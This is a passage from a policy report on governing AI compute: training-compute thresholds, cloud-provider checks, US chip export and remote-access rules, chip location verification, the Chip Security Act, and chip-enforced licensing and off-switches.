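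Egan and Heim, in a proposal that Ansari summarises, would have cloud providers add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at code or data. The provider doesn't know the chips' utilisation, so the cautious assumption is that every chip ran at full speed. At that speed, 28 million H100-hours would be enough for 10^26 FLOP. A customer running at 40% utilisation would set off the warning at that total with only 4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the provider could easily correct the mistake by asking for the developer's own figure.

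Network records add some evidence about what the chips are doing. Chips that train one model together have to exchange updates constantly, so a customer who asks for 29,000 chips with fast links is probably planning something different from a customer who asks for the same number of separate machines. Large training runs also draw high, steady power for weeks. Ansari found no published study of how often other heavy computing would look like training in power readings, and he argues that regulators need those error rates before they base decisions on the readings.

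These records cover only rented chips, and several of the largest developers own theirs, so better record-keeping won't fill the gap. Google, for example, trains its models on hardware in its own data centres, so a duty on cloud providers would require it to check itself.

### Recognising a training run

A provider could also try to use its measurements to tell whether a customer is training a model. Heim and colleagues, cited by Ansari, report that classifiers (programs that learn to sort examples into categories) can do this with 95% accuracy. The classifiers learned from the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains records from a research computing system at MIT, and recognised training across ten model designs. They used the whole cluster's power consumption and network traffic, and the activity of the processor cores and memory within each machine. Researchers at RAND, a think tank, suggest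 also looking at the proportion of a chip's instructions that multiply two numbers and add the result to a total. This operation makes up most of the work in a neural network.

A classifier that is 95% accurate could still raise mostly false alarms if few of the jobs it checks are AI training. Suppose that a provider runs 10,000 large jobs, that 100 of them are AI training, and that the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It would correctly flag 95 training jobs but also flag 495 of the other 9,900, so more than four-fifths of its alarms would be false. That is tolerable if the provider responds to an alarm by politely questioning the customer, but not if it disconnects them.

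The more serious problem is that the people who ran the jobs in the dataset had no reason to disguise them. A customer who wanted to hide a training run could insert pointless calculations, pause the chips at intervals or mix in other work until the measurements looked like those of a weather simulation. No one has systematically tested the classifiers against such tricks, which is why Ansari considers the classifiers ready for use only where customers cooperate. Disguise that wastes a fifth of the chips' time would make the run take 25% longer. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that adds about $35 million to the $139 million cost of a 10^26 run. A developer determined to avoid detection might pay that, but a careless one would have no reason to disguise its run.

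### The chip-export rule of January 2026

American export law now goes further than these proposals in what it requires companies to find out about their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports for the US Commerce Department, previously presumed that it would refuse applications to send advanced AI chips to China or Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips from 15 January 2026, and attached conditions in return.

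To qualify, a chip must have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. The H100 and H200 both have a TPP of 15,832 (about 990 trillion operations a second times 16 bits), according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). AMD's chip is just under the limit at 20,919. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so it remains subject to the old presumption of refusal.

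The seller must certify that the exports won't delay orders from American customers or take up foundry capacity that would otherwise serve them. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment to confirm that the chips perform as stated in the application. The seller must also list any remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose parent company is based in one of them.

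The Chinese buyer must also screen its own customers to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely, and it must control the training and inference capacity it rents out. The application has to describe those checks and the site's physical security. The Bureau of Industry and Security promises to confirm the certifications routinely, by any method it considers appropriate. But a company in China does the daily screening, and American officials would find it hard to inspect its customer records there.

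### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could already use the most advanced chips more easily by renting them in a third country. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips as operators there built data centres to serve China. In May 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the bureau told sellers to treat the training of models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible military use. But it had not clearly forbidden the rentals.

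The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts remote access to advanced chips. Since 19 November 2026, a seller has needed a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 TPP (total processing performance) in total to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s are enough to exceed the limit.

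"Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller can't protect itself by not asking. It has to obtain the data centre's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer, and be able to show them to the bureau. If the data centre refuses or can't supply the information, the bureau presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead. The checks also have to extend beyond the immediate customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the example of a customer from another country training a model for a Chinese company, which also counts towards the limit.

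Data-centre operators need permission even if they had no part in importing the chips. An operator that bought its chips for permitted customers must get a licence before it starts serving Chinese customers above the limit. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), operators that were already doing so had 90 days from the effective date to get one, which makes the deadline 17 February 2027. The rule combines the capacity of data centres that share work, even if their only links are digital, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading chips over several sites. Computing used solely for systems that recommend products or content is exempt if the exporter reports the arrangement.

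The same rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau considers diversion from these countries too likely. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt. Their suppliers must report each month what they shipped, how much, and to whom (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, but the bureau's summary names only the other five.

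The limit is strict compared with the training thresholds. Dividing 12,000,000 TPP by 16 bits gives a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would need 386 days to reach the EU's 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule therefore covers clusters far too small to train a leading model in a reasonable time. It also covers inference and fine-tuning, because it limits the capacity a customer can use at one time rather than the total compute used in training.

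The bureau's legal authority to do this is uncertain. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had earlier advised that the export regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over remote use, but Congress has not passed it. Nvidia says it is carrying out the new rule but favours legislation to give the rule an explicit basis, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*.

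The bureau has sharpened the dispute by claiming that part of the restriction isn't new. It interprets a 2023 control as having already required a licence when a Chinese company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has invited companies that broke this requirement to report themselves, though some of them presumably relied on its earlier advice.

Both rules are about who the customer is. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from getting around existing restrictions through third countries. An American developer could rent the same chips in Malaysia and skip every safety test without breaking the rule, while a Chinese developer that tested its models thoroughly would still need permission. National Law Review points out that the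 rule doesn't, by its terms, apply to chips inside the United States, since nobody has exported them. The rules do give a safety regulator a working example, because they require sellers and providers to collect ownership records and capacity figures that the regulator would also need to apply a threshold to careless developers.

### Getting more from less training compute

Thresholds are based on the assumption that training compute is a fair guide to what a model can do, and better algorithms steadily weaken that assumption. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Legislators therefore have a reason to lower the threshold, since a model with a dangerous ability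 may soon fall below it, but they also have a reason to raise it, since a fixed threshold covers more and more ordinary models as the largest runs grow. Raising the EU's figure to 10^26 would reduce the number of ordinary models covered but make it easier for a dangerous one to fall below the threshold.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on answers generated by a larger "teacher", also reduces training compute. Training a student with 10 billion weights on 5 trillion tokens of such text takes 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the EU threshold. Generating the text with a 400-billion-weight teacher takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so the total would stay below 10^25 even if the law counted both. Legislators can cover distillation explicitly, as New York's legislature did in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in 2025. That version covered models distilled from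 a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, whatever their FLOP total.

Fine-tuning somebody else's model takes even less compute. Training the 400-billion-weight model on another 100 billion tokens takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or less than 1% of the compute used in the original run. That could be enough to remove its safety training or to specialise it in a dangerous subject. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the duties of its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Most fine-tuning uses far less. If the weights are public, the person fine-tuning the model may have no duties under the Act and may need only a few dozen chips.

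A developer can also use more compute after training. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If a model writes 100,000 tokens on a hard problem instead of 1,000, the answer takes a hundred times as much compute, but the training total doesn't change. Two customers could therefore get quite different abilities from the same weights, depending on how many chips they rent. A limit on capacity, such as the one in the remote-access rule, would affect this kind of use, but a training threshold can't.

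Defenders of thresholds mostly accept these points and answer that a threshold is a first filter. It takes little effort to apply, and it can separate a few models that deserve scrutiny from the many thousands that don't before anyone has tested them. The developer or regulator then examines what the model can do. On this view, the EU's provision for adding models below the threshold is essential to the design.

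Supporters of compute thresholds also argue that the companies with the most compute use the better algorithms, so a new dangerous ability will probably appear first in a very large run. The threshold would catch that run, and governments would have some months or years to prepare before smaller developers caught up. Distillation fits the same pattern, because the student model needs a capable teacher model. This argument seems right about where dangerous abilities will first appear, but it is less reassuring about what happens later, since the number of developers who can reproduce the ability keeps growing and the threshold won't identify them.

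### Splitting a run between providers and sites

A developer that wants to avoid detection can divide its training among several providers. Chips in different companies' data centres lack fast links to one another, but the developer can use the providers one after another. It could rent 29,000 H100s from one provider for 25 days, save the weights and continue training at a second. After four such rentals, it would have performed 10^26 FLOP, and each provider would have recorded only 17 million chip-hours, below the cautious warning level of 28 million.

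Ansari regards this lack of coordination as the main weakness of customer checks. To fix this, providers would have to share their totals with one another or with a regulator, and recognise the same customer behind different company names. A regulator could require this within one country, but it would be much harder if the second provider were in a country without such a rule.

Training at several sites at once is technically harder. After each batch of data, the chips have to combine their proposed adjustments to the weights. For a model with 400 billion weights in 16-bit numbers, a full set of adjustments is 800 gigabytes. A cluster of 29,000 H100s could process a batch of 16 million tokens in about three seconds, but sending 800 gigabytes over a connection of one gigabit a second takes nearly two hours. Researchers have reduced the problem by compressing the adjustments and by letting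 each site train alone for hundreds of steps before combining results. Large companies can also buy much faster connections. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its first Gemini models across several of its data centres. Spreading a run this way does little to hide it, because a single company owns the buildings and holds all the records.

The harder case for regulators is decentralised training, in which scattered owners contribute chips over the ordinary internet. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 essay from Astral Codex Ten, puts the largest successful such run at about 0.1% of frontier scale. It gives no source, so the figure is only a rough guide. If a frontier run takes 10^27 FLOP, 0.1% of it is 10^24, a tenth of the EU's threshold. The run also used dedicated AI chips, which a government could trace in other ways. Phones and laptops would be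 far less efficient. The essay cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, and nobody could recruit that many in secret.

How long the gap lasts depends on how fast each kind of training grows. If frontier runs keep growing fourfold a year and decentralised ones grow eightfold, a thousandfold gap will take ten years to close. If decentralised runs grow fortyfold a year, it will take three. A decentralised run could produce a dangerous model before the gap closes, because better algorithms keep reducing the amount of training needed. For now, decentralised training is slower and more troublesome than renting a cluster, so a careless developer racing a competitor has no reason to choose it. It mainly appeals to people who expect a cloud provider to refuse or report them.

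## Verifying the identity and location of chips

A developer that expects cloud providers to turn it away can try to buy its own chips instead. If export law prohibits the sale, it can buy smuggled chips, and no provider will have a record of how it uses them. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor imports the chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabels them, sends them on to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

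Nobody has a reliable total for the chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI estimates that they make up about a third of the country's AI compute, and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. Nvidia responds that the diversion found in recent court cases came to less than half of one percent, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026). However, court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators discovered.

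Trade records don't settle where chips end up either. The American non-profit C4ADS (2026) used them to map several routes into China. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026, and that another $13.4 million worth travelled through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. The records are least informative for the largest route, which runs through layers of shell companies, including the owners of an importer that C4ADS puts at $4.6 billion.

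A regulator would depend less on paperwork if it could check the chips themselves. Engineers can already verify a chip's identity, and they can estimate how far away the chip is by timing its response to the check.

### How a chip proves its identity

The proof is an attestation, like the signed statement that guards video games against cheating. Designs vary, but the basic steps are:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip and issues a certificate containing a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature made with the secret key, but nobody can feasibly work out the secret key from it.
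2. When the chip starts, code fixed in its circuits checks that the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. It also computes a hash of the firmware, a short number that would almost certainly change if anyone altered the code.
3. The verifier, such as a regulator or the manufacturer, sends the chip a long random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip combines this number with the hash, signs the result with its secret key and sends it back.
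5. The verifier checks the signature against the certificate, confirms that the random number is the one it sent, and compares the hash with a list of approved firmware.

The random number prevents the owner from reusing a recorded reply after the chip has gone. A correct reply therefore shows that a device with that key has just answered, and that it started with approved firmware. It doesn't show who owns the device or where it is. It also doesn't show what the device is computing, because the developer's own programs run on top of the firmware.

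The proof is reliable only if the key stays secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. A smuggler who did this could ship the chip to Shanghai and load the key into an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would pass every check in the chip's place. They propose recognising each chip by its physical characteristics instead. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests, and it would have to work on hundreds of thousands of nearly identical chips.

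### Estimating location from delay

Satellite navigation works poorly inside a data centre, and an attacker can fake the signal with about $200 of equipment, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, by Brass and Aarne. Internet addresses are no more reliable. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 of Nvidia's B300 chips at internet addresses that appeared to be in China. Lava cautioned, according to The Vanguard USA, that the owner could have routed traffic through China from hardware elsewhere. A smuggler could likewise hide chips in China by routing their traffic through another country.

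Brass and Aarne prefer to measure delay. A server at a known place sends the challenge and times the signed reply. If t is the round-trip time and v the speed of the signal, the distance d to the chip satisfies

d ≤ v × t ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server messages a chip and gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them would take almost 20 milliseconds. A chip that replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds therefore can't be on Hainan.

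A chip's owner can delay its reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the distance allows. Suppose a smuggler puts a computer next to the Singapore server to receive challenges meant for a chip in China. The computer can't sign the reply without the chip's key, so it has to forward the challenge to China, and the server records the full travel time. Attestation therefore confirms which chip is replying, and the response time limits how far that chip can be from the server.

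The time a chip takes to reply to one server places it within a circle around that server, and a second server narrows the area. If two servers 600 kilometres apart each get a reply in 4 milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres of both. It is therefore where the two circles overlap, in a lens-shaped area 200 kilometres wide and about 530 kilometres long, about a seventh of the area of either circle. Servers in other directions would shrink this area further.

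Real networks widen these areas because data waits in queues and rarely takes the shortest path. Brass and Aarne trace a possible route from Moscow to New York, cities about 7,500 kilometres apart, that passes through St Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki and covers 11,050 kilometres. Even with no queues, the formula would show only that the chip was within 11,050 kilometres of the server. A server can send many challenges and keep the fastest reply, which removes most of the queueing delay but not the detour. Placing a server close to the data centre works better. With excellent server coverage, one method that Brass and Aarne cite achieved a median error below 10 kilometres, though the usual range runs up to 1,000.

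A slow reply therefore proves very little, since the chip may be far away or nearby on a poor connection. The method can show that a chip is near a permitted place, but not that it is in China. This is enough for export control if the law requires the owner to prove that the chip is somewhere allowed. The method works less well near borders. For example, Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 kilometres from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, a difference of one millisecond in the round trip.

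The distance limit also depends on the signal speed the regulator assumes. Radio signals travel at nearly 300,000 kilometres a second, so a chip with a radio or satellite link could be farther away than a limit based on fibre implies. A cautious regulator could assume the speed of light in a vacuum, which no signal can exceed, but a 10-millisecond reply would then allow 1,500 kilometres instead of 1,000. Brass and Aarne tried this with real delay figures and expect that many honest owners, perhaps more than half, would fail the stricter test. A regulator could instead base its limits on normal internet delays, but an owner could then deceive it by leasing a private fibre line, which avoids the queues and detours those limits allow for.

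Brass and Aarne estimate that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer attributes a higher figure to IAPS for the timing servers alone: 100 to 500 of them at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Some of that expense may be avoidable, since engineers have demonstrated the method on H100s with ordinary Google cloud servers. Even the highest figure is small compared with the price of the chips. According to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), Bloomberg reported Malaysian trade records showing that Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors in November 2025, worth about $787 million, or about $45,000 each. At that price, $12.5 million would buy fewer than 280 of them. Investigating the chips that failed the check would be an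 additional expense.

### Registries, inspections and declarations

A timed reply is most useful when there is a record to compare it with. A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, buyer and expected location. Mobile networks already use a simpler version. A phone transmits its identification number when it connects, and the network blocks the phone if that number is on a list of stolen phones. CNAS (2025) proposed that the Bureau of Industry and Security require notice of every export, re-export and change of owner for controlled AI chips, which would amount to a registry. But a registry records only what owners report, so a smuggler can move a chip to China without updating its entry.

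Inspectors can visit and count the chips, but an owner can prepare for the visit. In a case that CNAS describes, a smuggler ordered 2,400 chips through a Malaysian shell company, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Regular timed checks would have given investigators a clue soon after the chips were shipped, because all 2,400 would have stopped responding.

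| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Timed reply | The chip is within a certain distance of a server | Works only while the chip is on and connected |
| Site inspection | The chips were present on the day of the visit | Costly to repeat, and the owner can stage the scene |
| Video inspection | The same, without the travel | Easier to stage, or to fake with AI |
| Sworn declaration | Who is answerable if the statement is false | Depends on honesty and fear of penalties |
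| Registry | Where each chip should be and who owns it | Contains only what owners report |

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, compares location methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It rates timed replies and physical inspections as the most feasible, ahead of video and mail-in inspections, inventory software and other ways of locating a device. Timed replies are more cost-effective than inspections and easier to scale to more chips. The paper recommends timed replies for routine checks and sending inspectors to follow up on suspicious cases.

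They support location checks with reservations. They call the cost "feasible but non-trivial", which is less encouraging than Brass and Aarne's estimate, and argue that the checks' shortcomings have received too little attention. They expect the checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but not to stop it. They would also make one body responsible for knowing where every chip should be, even after several sales, and have a certified third party run the timing servers.

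IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timed replies provide little information during shipping and storage, before anyone has installed the chips. Smugglers prefer to act at this stage. American officials have tried to track chips in transit by hiding tracking devices in shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices can expose a particular route, but they wouldn't work for long if every smuggler knew which boxes to search.

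How strong the check must be depends on who owns the chips. Brass and Aarne distinguish owners who would spend little on cheating and fear discovery, owners who would spend a lot but still want to stay hidden, and owners, such as hostile states, who don't mind being discovered. Simple methods will probably be enough for a large American technology company with a reputation to protect. They will probably be enough for a careless company too, since extracting keys or leasing private fibre makes sense only for an owner with something to hide.

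### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks a condition of export. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes the original bill as covering chips in the two main export-control categories for advanced AI hardware. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its central provisions. Within a year of the bill becoming law (180 days in the original version), the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic inspections, and the department would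 decide which to accept. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be unannounced, so owners might have time to move things before a visit. The wording would still allow surprise inspections.

Supporters stress that the bill would not require features that could disable a chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page, claims that the bill forbids such features, but the clause it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring them.

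The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Former congressional staff told Semafor that Nvidia had made a similar case in private the year before. According to Freedom Bunker's summary of their account, the company told them that tracking would require entirely new technology and would be easy to fool.

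But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this", as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports. Foster added that they never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. His memory of a private conversation isn't strong evidence, but the H100 demonstration supports his claim that the technology exists. Tee and Happel's warning about stolen keys gives some support to the claim that a determined owner could fool it. The industry therefore has a much stronger case that chip tracking could be insecure than that it can't be done.

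Critics also worry, as Transformer describes, that foreign buyers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, whose chips would carry no American checks. This risk grows as Huawei's chips improve, but in 2025 they were still far behind Nvidia's in quality, and Huawei could make far fewer of them.

By December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, along with two other measures against Chinese access to chips and chipmaking tools. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports from unnamed sources that Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed on 3 December and that the measures had changed little. The leaders had not yet released the final text, and Congress had not passed it. Its chances of passing were good, since Congress has passed the defence bill every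 year for half a century. Eastland describes the Act's requirement as location tracking "or inventory monitoring", so the Commerce Department might accept a method that CSET rates below timed replies.

### The Senate hearing on Nvidia

On the day of Scott's approval, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, which Scott chairs. In 2025 Huang had claimed there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. He now told the senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but placed it far down the supply chain, with "our customer's customer's customer", according to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*.

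Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, which is under criminal investigation and whose former executive had a relationship with Huang. He said that he did not believe the company had diverted chips, and that Nvidia was still investigating. His account of Nvidia's own inspections shows how such checks can fail. He said that customers often leave computers in their boxes for weeks or months. Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes him as saying that Nvidia eventually got the impression that Megaspeed "didn't want us to look at all the boxes". A timed check would not have helped, because a boxed chip is not powered on and cannot respond.

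Nvidia says it stopped all sales to Megaspeed in June 2025, five months before the GB300 imports in the Malaysian records. If Nvidia and the records are both right, Megaspeed got those chips through someone else. Bloomberg also reported that Nvidia's disclosures to the government understated its sales to Megaspeed by about 50,000 chips.

None of this establishes that Nvidia meant its chips to reach China. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, heard from the company's top lawyer in private and then told reporters that Nvidia's controls had probably been those of a video-game chipmaker, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). If he is right, smugglers took advantage of a careless seller, and better checks on sellers could reduce smuggling even if the smugglers were hard to catch.

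### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

By then, Nvidia had begun to require a form of the tracking that its industry association doubted. Its Fleet Intelligence software began in December 2025 as an optional tool for customers who wanted to monitor their own chips. TRT World reported at the time that the software estimated a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, and that Nvidia planned to offer it first on Blackwell chips.

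The software measures power use, temperature, the state and configuration of the hardware, and network delay. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), citing The Register, explains that the software signs these measurements with a certificate built into the chip at manufacture and sends them to Nvidia. Nvidia or the Bureau of Industry and Security can then compare the result with the location on the export licence. Temperature and power readings can show that a chip is in use or has suddenly become idle, but not where it is.

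On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require overseas "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, to install the software. CBS News says the requirement covers some of these companies, while other outlets say it covers all of them. Nvidia also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips were still there. It has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities*.

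Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips when Nvidia made the announcement. This is a large trial, but it covers about half of one percent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counted, a total that includes other makers' chips. The new requirement should raise that number, but it applies to cloud companies that Nvidia knows about, and smuggled chips often pass through distributors and short-lived shell companies that would never install the software.

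Nvidia also runs the system itself, which creates a conflict of interest that CSET's proposal for a third-party operator would avoid. Nvidia earns money from the customers it checks, and if it reported missing chips, it might lose a customer and damage its reputation. An outside operator would have less reason to give a good customer the benefit of the doubt.

### What a chip's location leaves out

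A chip's location is a poor guide to who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Its signed reply would be the same in either case. The remote-access rule of November 2026 relies on customer records because the chip can't show who is using it.

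A model's published weights may reveal which type of chip its developer used. UnemploymentLabs, an independent research group, recently examined the weights of Chinese models including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3.1. Before training, a program fills a model's weights with random numbers, and the chip divides this job among its processing units. Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132 of these units and its Blackwell chips 148 or 152, so each type leaves a different pattern. The researchers reproduced the patterns and concluded that the developers had used Blackwell chips, which American firms may not sell to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*, the researchers cautioned that the match doesn't reveal where the chips were or how the developers got access to them. The developers might have rented them abroad. The method also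 works only on models whose weights are published.

Nobody can tell from a chip's location how carefully its owner uses it. In the Hugging Face case, nobody has suggested that OpenAI's chips were in the wrong country, and checking their location in July 2026 by timing their replies would not have given anyone a reason to stop the test.

The same tools could still help a safety regulator find the developers it needs to question. Brass and Aarne suggest that a regulator could look for large groups of chips in one area, which may indicate a training cluster. This would require much more precise location estimates than export control does, because an estimate that is off by more than a few kilometres can't distinguish one large cluster from several small ones nearby. A registry would be a simpler way to find developers who report honestly, including careless ones.

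## Licences and limits enforced by the chip

A timed reply can reveal that a chip has left its permitted location, but the chip keeps working for whoever now has it. Under offline licensing, the chip would stop once it had used up its licence, and the new owner would have to ask a regulator for another. The chip needs no constant network connection, because the owner can request licences by email and load them by hand. This suits data centres that keep their chips off the internet for security.

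O'Gara and colleagues cite a similar scheme, Intel On Demand, in which customers already buy licences to unlock certain functions of their chips. A regulator's version would cover the whole chip and would have to withstand owners with strong reasons to break it.

### One licence from start to finish

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. A licence is a small file containing an allowance, the identity number of one chip and a serial number of its own. Petrie's example allows 10^15 clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The process has five steps:

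1. The owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number, along with anything else the regulator asks for, such as the chip's location and purpose.
2. If the regulator approves, it signs a licence with its secret key and returns it.
3. The chip checks the signature against the regulator's public key, which is part of the firmware. It also checks that the licence names this chip, and that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has already used.
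4. The chip records the serial number in memory that the owner can't easily change, adds the allowance to a meter and starts work.
5. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero the chip stops and looks for another licence, and without one it refuses to compute.

The identity number prevents an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips, and the serial number prevents a chip from using the same licence twice.

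An H100 runs at roughly 1.75 billion cycles a second, so a licence for 10^15 cycles lasts about 6.6 days. A training run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes 29,000 H100s about 100 days, would need about fifteen licences per chip. If the regulator learned of a danger halfway through, it could end the run within a week by issuing no more licences, provided the owner had none saved. To discourage stockpiling, Petrie suggests that the regulator ask for an attestation that the chip has used its earlier licences before issuing a new one.

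The record of used licences has to survive a power cut and resist tampering. The safest place to store it is in microscopic fuses that the chip can blow but never restore. Petrie guesses that a chip may have only tens or hundreds of these to spare. If each licence uses up one fuse and the chip has 100, each licence has to last about 18 days to cover five years of use. Longer licences are less trouble for the owner, but they let a smuggled chip run for longer before it stops.

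Clock cycles measure how long a chip is in use, whatever it is doing, so the same licence covers training a model and simulating the weather. This keeps the design simple, because the chip doesn't have to detect training. O'Gara and colleagues list more selective meters, such as one that counts the data passing between chips, which would single out work that spreads a model over many chips.

A chip without a licence could slow down rather than stop. In the version that Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed in 2024, it would drop to 1% of its normal performance, according to Ansari. At that speed, 29,000 chips would do the work of 290, and the 100-day run would take 27 years, but the chips could still handle small jobs.

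### Thousands of switches on one chip

A firmware lock is quick to deploy, but an attacker with good equipment may need to defeat only one mechanism on each chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes a design that spreads the check over thousands of small circuits called security blocks. Each block controls something the chip can't do without, such as part of its addition circuitry or a switch that routes data left or right. A block has an allowance of zero when the power comes on and works only after it receives a valid licence. Engineers call this a dead man's switch. Because the chip stops by itself without a licence, a smuggler can't keep it running by shielding it from an "off" signal.

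Each block produces its own random 128-bit number and accepts only a licence with a signature for that number. An old licence won't work, because the next number will be different. Even if a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, used two licences per block every day for five years, the chance that a new number matched any earlier one would be about one in 10^25. The blocks store only the regulator's public key, so a thief who takes the chip apart finds no secret to copy.

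A block needs up to 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would need up to 400 million, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. The share of transistors is a poor measure of the engineering effort, because designers would have to fit the blocks into crowded circuits without slowing the chip down. Petrie accepts that this could complicate the layout.

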